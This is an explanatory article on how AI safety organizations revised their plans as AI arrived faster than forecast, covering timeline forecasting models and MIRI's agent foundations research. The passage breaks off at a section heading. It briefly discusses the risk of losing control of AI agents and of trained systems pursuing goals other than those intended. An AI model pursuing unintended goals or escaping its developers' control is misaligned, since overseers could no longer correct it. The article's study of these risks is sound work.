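# How AI safety organizations revised their strategies when AI capabilities arrived sooner than planned

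## Which organizations planned for advanced AI before 2018, and when language models arrived

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Before 2018, only a handful of organizations planned seriously for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and most of them expected to have decades to prepare. Large language models upset that expectation. These are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually with further training to follow instructions. Between 2019 and 2023 they went from writing passable paragraphs to passing professional exams, and every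 organization with a long plan had to ask how much of it they still had time to finish.

### The organizations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of these organizations and dates from 2000. By the mid-2010s its staff worked mainly on agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should decide, learn and reason about itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), its researchers began with human enhancement and catastrophic risks of every kind, and turned toward AI around 2011. Sandberg was an insider, and he calls his history neither unbiased nor complete. Both institutes were small. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*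 (2015), reported revenue of $1,237,557 for MIRI in 2014 and a budget of about $1 million for FHI in 2013. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group led by the physicist Max Tegmark, gave out research grants from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk. It received more than 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total.

Open Philanthropy, called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, became the field's main funder. It started as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In 2016 it recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. CHAI's stated goal is to turn AI research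 toward "provably beneficial systems". 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, guided people into the field. In 2017 it published a guide to careers in AI policy by Miles Brundage of FHI, mentioned in the *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017).

OpenAI (2015) launched that December as a nonprofit research company with $1 billion in pledges, roughly 800 times MIRI's 2014 revenue. But its founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

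Four more organizations started when language models already worked. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2015 and 2016. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded the same year as Anthropic, does theoretical research on aligning future systems. Its testing team, ARC Evals, became a separate nonprofit, METR, in 2023. METR studies advanced AI agents to learn whether developers "are on track to lose control of them". Redwood Research does applied alignment work. It had a project under way by August 2021 and more than $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Redwood Research* entry.

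OpenAI and Anthropic build the systems that the other organizations worry about, but they count as safety planners because building those systems was their plan for safety. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI argued that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to affect how AGI turns out, and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. (*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is a newer statement.) Critics reject the label because they think a company at the cutting edge brings the dangerous technology closer. MIRI's staff shared that concern, and in 2017 they kept some of their own safety research private in case it helped others build AGI faster. People who agree about the dangers still disagree about whether an additional careful developer does more to influence who reaches AGI first or to speed everyone up.

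### What the plans were for

Organizations that planned for "AGI" did not always mean the same thing by it. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses a looser definition, systems "generally smarter than humans". The Charter's definition leaves much less to judgment, because an observer could in principle check it against a list of occupations. A claim that AGI is near, or already here, can therefore depend on which definition the speaker has in mind.

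Open Philanthropy preferred a term that set aside the comparison with human minds. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organization, added a more detailed version that any one of three developments would satisfy:

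- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks behind most full-time jobs worldwide, or behind more than half of all wages.
- A technology centered on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

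Transformative AI might therefore come before AGI. A system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments could transform the world while lacking many ordinary human abilities. Forecasts for the two can differ, so comparing two organizations' dates without checking their definitions can make the organizations seem to disagree when they don't.

In AI safety, a timeline is a person's or organization's probability distribution over when advanced AI will arrive. "Short" timelines put much of the probability on the near future. Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years covers only one point on the distribution. Someone could accept it and still think the most likely date was half a century away.

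Alignment work also changed once there were language models to align. OpenAI (2023) described two stages in making a model like GPT-4. In pretraining, the model learns from large amounts of data to predict, reason and solve problems. In post-training, developers adjust its behavior toward human values and preferences, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training favors answers like those they rate highly. A form of alignment had thus become a step in making a commercial product. It was unclear whether such methods would work for much stronger systems, and ARC's researchers expect that modern techniques would lead to severe misalignment if scaled up far enough.

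### From AlphaGo to agents

As Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, point out, Open Philanthropy began its AI work in 2015, two years before the transformer and seven before ChatGPT. These are the events against which to date any change of plan:

| Date | Event | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | DeepMind's program beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one |
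| June 2017 | Transformer | Google researchers publish the neural network design behind modern language models |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI's model writes coherent passages from a short prompt |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | A model more than 100 times larger picks up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Anyone with a browser can talk to a capable language model |
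| March 2023 | GPT-4 | One general model passes a wide range of academic and professional exams |
| September 2024 | First reasoning models | OpenAI's o1 works through a problem at length before it answers |
| 2025 to 2026 | Agents | Models operate computers and write and run code by themselves; by late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |

The order in which AI capabilities arrived mattered as well as the speed. GiveWell's staff had noted in 2015 that losing control of an AI would seem to require an agent, a system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences, and that powerful tools without that structure might come first. Karnofsky had argued that this order could substantially change the situation for anyone preparing. Events roughly followed it. For several years, language models were capable enough for safety researchers to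 experiment on, but they mostly answered prompts and could not work for long on their own. An organization that had expected these capabilities later could therefore still have better research opportunities than it had planned for.

### The four parts of a plan

Each plan involved an expected date for advanced AI, the work to be done, the time that work needed, and the change it was meant to bring about. A plan could succeed only if the work was finished and its results reached the people building AI before advanced AI arrived. In 2017, MIRI's staff asked which research paths were likely to "pay out before we hit AGI".

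A timeline is a probability distribution, so whether a project will finish in time is a matter of degree. A project's expected value is roughly its payoff multiplied by the probability that AI arrives after the project is complete. Suppose that in 2016 a funder gives an 80% chance to AGI arriving after 2031 and a 98% chance to its arriving after 2019. If new evidence lowers those figures to 40% and 90%, a fifteen-year project loses half its expected value, while a three-year project loses less than a tenth. Shorter timelines therefore change the ranking of projects, with the slowest losing the most value.

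GiveWell's staff wrote in a 2015 overview that the largest risks from advanced AI were "probably still at least couple of decades away". They considered funding research and the people to do it, in order to be better prepared when the technology came. They warned that a mature research effort might have to be under way years or longer before then, and that nurturing one could be a long-term project. They also recognized that early efforts would prove redundant if the important work became possible only when the risks were close and easier to understand, because others would do it then.

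The Berkeley center had a more definite schedule. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that they wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field and draw more researchers into it. They also forecast a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field. The forecast covered only the center's growth, which was a means to those goals. A student who entered a five-year doctoral program there in 2017 would have finished in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. The training would still have been useful, but the slower benefits, from graduates becoming professors and training their own students, would have come later.

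OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that it was "hard to predict" when human-level AI might come within reach, and that it would be important to have a leading research institution when it did. This plan depends less on when human-level AI arrives than on staying in the lead, which requires funding.

### Telling timelines apart from other causes

Almost every organization changed course after 2018, but not necessarily because of language models. Attributing a change to them requires checking whether the organization gave shorter timelines as its reason at the time, not only in later recollection, and whether failed research, money, politics or administration would explain the change equally well.

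The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is the clearest case of an organization whose changes coincided with AI advances but were not caused by them. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, the year of GPT-3, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, a little over a year after GPT-4. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His account is one side of a dispute, but the details fit it. FHI had won £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018 and could not spend a large part of it, and its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions. FHI's earlier turn toward AI was not a response to faster progress either. It began in 2009, seven years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when Bostrom set out to write a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

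Financial motives are harder to separate from beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive. OpenAI announced a new legal structure, OpenAI LP, in March 2019, a month after GPT-2. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that day in *The OpenAI Mission* that the purpose was "in particular to raise more capital" for building safe AGI. But how much capital a developer needs, and how urgently, depends partly on what its leaders think larger models will soon be able to do, so the decision may also reflect a belief about timing. The renaming of Open Philanthropy is easier to explain, because Coefficient Giving (2025) attributed it to a wish to work with more donors. Politics can also lead a funder to change its plans even if its forecast stays the same. Berger and Oehlsen write that AI's growing economic importance has brought "a new and well-financed opposition" to many safety efforts, which is reason enough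 to reconsider which policy work to support.

Several organizations had allowed for the early arrival of advanced AI before any large language model existed, so it is only partly true that AI came "sooner than planned". In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), published that April, the staff reported that they had moved toward shorter timelines, partly because of AlphaGo, but said their strategy had already been heading the same way for other reasons. In the same quarter, Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI ran a workshop on what could be done quickly if AI capabilities grew much faster than the median expectation, while a survey that FHI researchers had helped run gave a 50% chance of high-level AI within 45 years. Open Philanthropy's 10% estimate, which Berger and Oehlsen remember as feeling "very bold at the time", dates from 2016. The organizations differed a good deal in how much of their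 money and staff time had gone into work that could finish by the early dates.

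## How forecasts of the arrival date were built and where they went wrong

How much an organization ought to have set aside for an early arrival depended on its forecast, and for most of the 2010s nobody had published a forecast detailed enough for others to scrutinize. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy in 2016, concluded that forecasters knew very little. His own 70% interval for human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years. The most common method was to estimate how much computation the human brain performs, then find the year in which a machine of that power would become affordable. Muehlhauser put little weight on this method because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, most of the AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the bottleneck, and he saw no clear way to extrapolate advances such as better algorithms.

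Four years later Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, built a much more careful version of the same method. It became the landmark forecast of the early 2020s, and its largest error was in projecting algorithmic progress.

### The biological anchors model

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when an AI project could afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single model that would amount to transformative AI when run in many copies. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

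The calculation estimates how much computation the training would require with 2020 algorithms and how much a developer could afford in each later year. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

For the requirement, Cotra took the human brain as proof that some finite amount of computation is enough. Her central estimate was that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she allowed a transformative model ten times as much, since the network designs of 2020 seemed cruder than the brain. The cost of training a neural network of that size is then a product:

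training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F, about 10¹⁶, is the computation the model performs in one "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Cotra's central figure for P was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows a little more slowly than P because α is about 0.8. H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word but could be months or years for learning a difficult new skill from scratch. Cotra thought every value from one second to several years plausible and named H as her biggest source of uncertainty.

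Three of the six "anchors" use this formula with short, medium and long horizons, and a fourth changes the number of parameters. The other two count biological computation directly. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Cotra raised that figure by about three orders of magnitude because engineers' devices are rarely as efficient as nature's. For evolution, she assumed 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, over about a billion years. That comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

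Cotra also assigned less probability to the lowest compute requirements. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10²³ FLOP, and if that amount were enough to transform the economy, some company would probably have done it already. The table gives her weights, with median estimates from a summary by Epoch AI, a research organization that measures trends in AI.

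| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback within weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
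| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

Cotra estimated the affordable amount of computation from three trends. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Effective compute, which has to grow until it meets the requirement, is the computation a developer can buy multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

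Cotra's probability for each year is the share of the weighted distribution that a developer could afford by that year. She estimated about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She also reported about 15% by 2036, which is directly comparable to Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10% within two decades.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

In 2020 these figures were close to Cotra's overall opinion, but by 2022 Cotra's timeline had shortened. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. The revision came before ChatGPT, since *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) linked to it on 3 August.

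Cotra's top reason for revising her forecast was that she had lowered the bar for what AI would need to do. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon produce others that could do science. For example, if building an AI scientist would take the field ten more years, AI researchers that worked ten times as fast would do it in one.

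The lower bar also changed Cotra's estimate of the training requirement. In the original report, the main argument for long horizons was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently. A model that only writes and tests code similar to its training data might not need that ability, so Cotra gave more weight to short horizons. She also added an anchor for a language model simply scaled up to the size of a brain.

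Cotra's other reasons for moving her median by ten years were smaller. Computation in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. Progress in deep learning had not stalled, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. She also thought that commercial success would attract investment and speed up research, which her trend lines had left out. Faster research could include work on algorithms, but she did not raise her estimate of their rate of improvement by much, so the largest error in the model remained mostly uncorrected.

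Cotra acknowledged opposing pressures when revising her forecast in public. A big change would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which gave her an incentive to change it too little. But most of her social circle already believed in short timelines and had built careers on that belief, which pushed her toward a shorter forecast.

### The growth rate that was too low

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, locates the error by comparing yearly growth rates in effective compute. The forecasts had it growing about 3.6 times a year, while Epoch AI's later data showed 10.7 times. In the later data, physical computation contributed a factor of 3.6 (matching the forecasts' total only by coincidence) and better algorithms a factor of 3.0. The forecasts had assumed only about 1.3 for algorithms, which implies about 2.8 for physical computation.

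For example, GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP is twelve orders of magnitude below a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, which is close to the medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing that gap takes 12/log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (as forecast) | 22 | 2042 |
| 4.7 (correcting physical computation only) | 18 | 2038 |
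| 8.3 (correcting algorithms only) | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7 (correcting both) | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the algorithms alone recovers nine of the ten years.

The example assumes constant growth, unlike Cotra's model. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 combine to give growth of about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, which gives a date of 2050. The slowdown she expected in spending therefore also affected the forecast, and it has not happened yet. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those totals include all the companies' computation, such as answering customers, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of the largest training run.

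Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown (2020). They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that image recognition was a narrow problem with a clear score that researchers could work on directly, whereas nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative model.

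Cotra's choice of study and her downward adjustment both made her estimate of algorithmic progress too low. Later research found that the measured speed of this progress can differ tenfold between tasks, with the fastest gains on hard tasks that still have plenty of room for improvement. Matching a 2012 image classifier, by contrast, had become easy. On a logarithmic scale, the downward adjustment explains about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0, and the choice of study explains the rest. Cotra had warned readers that, of the model's four main components, algorithmic progress was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about".

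### Why the model's own uncertainty did not show the problem

Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2031 and put a fifth of its probability after 2100. Nearly all of that spread came from the training requirement, which ranged over more than a dozen orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that the model used single values instead of distributions for how fast hardware prices would fall and algorithms would improve. He concluded that the model was overconfident despite this wide range. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did.

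The arithmetic supports him. With growth of 3.6-fold a year, making the requirement ten times smaller brings the date forward by less than two years. The requirement would have to be about 300,000 times smaller to bring the date forward by ten years, as the corrected growth rate does. An error in the rate has a larger effect because it compounds. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead of the forecast 1.3-fold, after a decade they are more than 4,000 times better than forecast.

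If Cotra had given even a one-in-four chance to growth of 10.7 times a year, the model would have shown a one-in-four chance of transformative AI by about 2032 for the same gap of twelve orders of magnitude. The single value of 3.6 gives no chance of closing that gap by then, so any early probability has to come from the anchors that require less compute. Cotra did publish aggressive and conservative versions alongside her best guess, with a spreadsheet that let readers change the inputs. But the headline distribution did not average over the growth rates. According to Astral Codex Ten's reading of the debate, it gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as the present median forecast.

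At least one early reader, the blogger Nostalgebraist, came close to finding the fault. He argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, and his main candidate was Moore's law, the long-running growth in computer chip power. His criticism about Moore's law has not held up, but he added in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

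### Davidson's feedback model and the 2025 check

The *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, replaced some of Cotra's fixed trends with feedback. In Davidson's model, progress in hardware and algorithms depends on how much research goes into them. As AI can do a larger share of tasks, investors spend more on it and AI systems do more of the research, which speeds up further progress.

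Davidson's model forecasts the length of the transition as well as its date. Davidson put about four orders of magnitude of effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap would take seven years. With the feedback it takes about three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, and AI well beyond human ability follows within another year. An organization that waited for AI to have visible economic effects would therefore have only a few years to act. The feedback also moved the median arrival of AGI from 2053 to 2043.

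In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's measurements and recalculated the model, which then gave a date of about 2030 for AGI. Crox had both raised the growth rates for computation and algorithms and lowered the training requirement, although Astral Codex Ten credits the whole shift to the better data. The faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034, and the lower training requirement accounted for the remaining years. Crox derived that requirement from an estimate that the models of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and acknowledged that this percentage was hard to ground in data. The 2030 date therefore depends partly on Crox's judgment, though there is strong evidence that the original growth rates were too low.

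### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, rejected the whole approach. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins with a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted human-level AI for about 2010. His hardware forecast was very accurate, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

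Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on three factors: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available computing power on a graph, but the growth of knowledge is much harder to quantify, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power AGI requires. Not knowing any one of these factors is enough to ruin the forecast. He also didn't think forecasters could use the brain's computing power to estimate what AGI requires, because biology is inefficient and a builder who understood intelligence could manage with far less computation.

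One reply is that the model sets a rough upper limit on the arrival date, which Epoch AI called a "soft upper bound". Training an enormous network is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI. If that route would work, someone will have taken it or found a cheaper one by the time it becomes affordable, so a new method would only bring the date forward. But Yudkowsky doubted that the brute-force route works at all. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up unchanged, would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

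Yudkowsky has so far been wrong on that point, although developers did change the design and later added a great deal of training on reasoning. Astral Codex Ten finds that no new paradigm had displaced deep learning by 2026 and that progress has stayed mostly smooth and measurable. It also gives him credit for separately arguing that AGI would probably come before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find it too slow and invent something better. The first possibility now looks likely.

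An arrival in 2032 is consistent with treating 2050 as an upper limit, but Cotra offered 2050 as her median, and a reader who planned around it would have had 18 fewer years than expected. Yudkowsky was also right about where such a model would be fragile, since the large error was in how fast knowledge about algorithms would grow. But he went too far in treating ignorance of that rate as permanent. Epoch AI later measured it, and with the measured value Cotra's framework gives dates close to those that many forecasters now defend.

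### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Newer forecasts mostly start from what AI systems can already do. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that a model completes on half of its attempts. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. By early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, those of newer models were doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

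If that pace held, by the autumn of 2027 models would be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, or around 170 hours, and about twelve months later, tasks that take a full working year. This extrapolation deserves some caution because most of METR's tasks involve software, an area where AI companies work especially hard to improve their models, and have answers that a computer can check. But a broader measure, Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a similar acceleration. It has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

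Measuring the horizon has become difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. People who follow the data closely still guess too low. In mid-January the longest measured horizon was about five hours. By February, a METR staff member judged in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that January's forecasts for the whole year were already much too conservative.

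The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In mid-2026 the group estimated the date in three ways, using time horizons, company revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding. For the uplift estimate, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put current uplift at 2, made up of a human baseline of 1 and an AI contribution of 1. He assumed AI's contribution would double every five months and the Automated Coder would arrive when uplift reached 20, with AI contributing 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives an arrival date of spring 2028.

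The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value for uplift. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, though the employees surveyed may well overestimate. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to early 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to the second half of 2027.

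All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing. They also adjust the output by hand. One of the three forecasters lowered his or her model's 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60% to allow for unknown errors.

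The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Eli Lifland's median for AI that matches top human experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, partly because the group corrected its model and partly because AI was helping programmers less than the group had assumed. In its mid-2026 update, the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

Other forecasters remain far more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records.

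### How definitions spread the dates

These forecasts concern different events, so part of the distance between them is not disagreement.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | A developer can afford to train a model with the impact of the Industrial Revolution | Median about 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI, with the automation of AI research as a sufficient first step | Median about 2040 |
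| Crox, 2025 | AI can do every task in the economy | About 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 (one forecaster) |
| Lifland, January 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

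Muehlhauser showed in 2016 that human-level AI can be defined in very different ways. His own definition required AI to match the median worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human cost. Someone concerned with jobs might prefer 70% of occupations at human cost, while someone concerned with loss of control might choose only a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security. A standard that covers every occupation isn't met until AI masters the last one, and by then AI will probably be far better than people at most of the others. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone covers every occupation, while the Automated Coder milestone covers only one, in which AI is already strong. Cotra moved her own forecast earlier mainly because she lowered the standard AI had to meet.

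The forecasts also come with different conditions. Cotra's 2020 model estimates when training becomes affordable, and building the system could take longer. The AI Futures Project now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The institute's medians exclude the possibility that the milestone doesn't arrive this century, and would be later if they included it.

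Different definitions don't explain the whole spread. Lifland's median was 12 to 15 years earlier than the panel's, even though his milestone, matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is at least as hard to reach as the panel's, which was beating the 90th percentile of professionals. People who agree closely on what today's models can do still disagree by more than a decade about how soon models will be able to do the rest of skilled work.

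## MIRI: from mathematical theory to a campaign for an international halt

MIRI's plan depended on finishing a theory of alignment before anyone built AGI. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) recounts that MIRI had originally set out, in 2000, to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people concerned with existential risk.

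MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013, and none of the reasons it gave concerned when advanced AI would arrive (MIRI, 2013). FHI and a new center at Cambridge were doing more public outreach, and they had prestige that MIRI couldn't match. Good research on strategy was hard to buy because very few people could do it. But a clearly stated mathematical problem could interest a mathematician who had no opinion about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

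### What agent foundations tried to achieve

Standard models of decision-making put the agent outside the world it acts on, like a chess player looking down at a board. A real AI would be a small part of the world, would have to reason about itself, and might contain parts that work against each other. Researchers in agent foundations looked for mathematics that describes such an agent. In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called the aim "deconfusion", meaning getting to the point where people can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He explained that the results were not meant to tell anyone directly how to build an aligned AGI.

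The Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky was writing up for mathematicians in 2013, is a good example. Imagine an AI that acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions in advance, because the point of building a successor is to find actions that the first AI couldn't. So it needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves safe really is safe. For each statement S of the form "this action is safe", it has to prove

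□S → S

where □S means that a proof of S exists in T. By Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, T can prove this implication only if it can already prove S. The AI can therefore vouch for its successor only where it doesn't need the successor's help. It could settle for a successor that reasons in a weaker system than T, but that successor would face the same problem, and each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. An AI that rewrites itself would meet this difficulty again and again, and Yudkowsky worried that one bad rewrite could permanently change what it was trying to do.

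MIRI's best-known result concerns a related gap. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so it can't describe a machine that is unsure whether an unproved theorem is true. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers developed a way to describe such a machine, called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements, and requires that no fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but Soares valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign such probabilities. Methods of this kind also produced most of MIRI's progress on the successor problem, since an AI can be highly confident in its later judgments without the certainty that Löb's theorem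 rules out.

Garrabrant's logical induction result came early. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016), Soares recalled saying that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of the open problems within five years. He counted logical induction as serious progress on two or three of them.

### Why MIRI thought theory had to come first

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, defended the plan against skepticism from Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky had little hope that MIRI could approach an unprepared AGI project "30 years from now" and hand over results that would make its AI safe. He thought its developers would need to have designed for safety from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design very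 differently when they need guarantees than when they just want something that works. He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms".

Steinhardt saw more of a sliding scale, on which more technical work on safety would let developers add safety later. Karnofsky doubted that the work should start yet. In MIRI's summary of the debate (2014), he argued that many of the hardest problems would be best solved later, with the help of more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky answered that AI might develop faster than anyone would like, leaving no time to use the better tools, and that AI able to help this much might not be safe.

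Yudkowsky's answer was a good reason not to wait for the better tools, but it was also a reason to doubt his own plan. If AI developed too fast for those tools to arrive in time, there could also be too little time to finish the theory.

Soares later added that theory should come first because creating intelligence doesn't require understanding it. Human brains evolved without anyone understanding how they work, and people now pursue goals that evolution did not select for, such as enjoying sex while using birth control. Developers might likewise produce AGI through training and find that it pursues something other than what they trained it for. The ability to build AGI could therefore come well before the ability to direct it, unless somebody worked separately on how to direct it.

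### The chain of events MIRI hoped for

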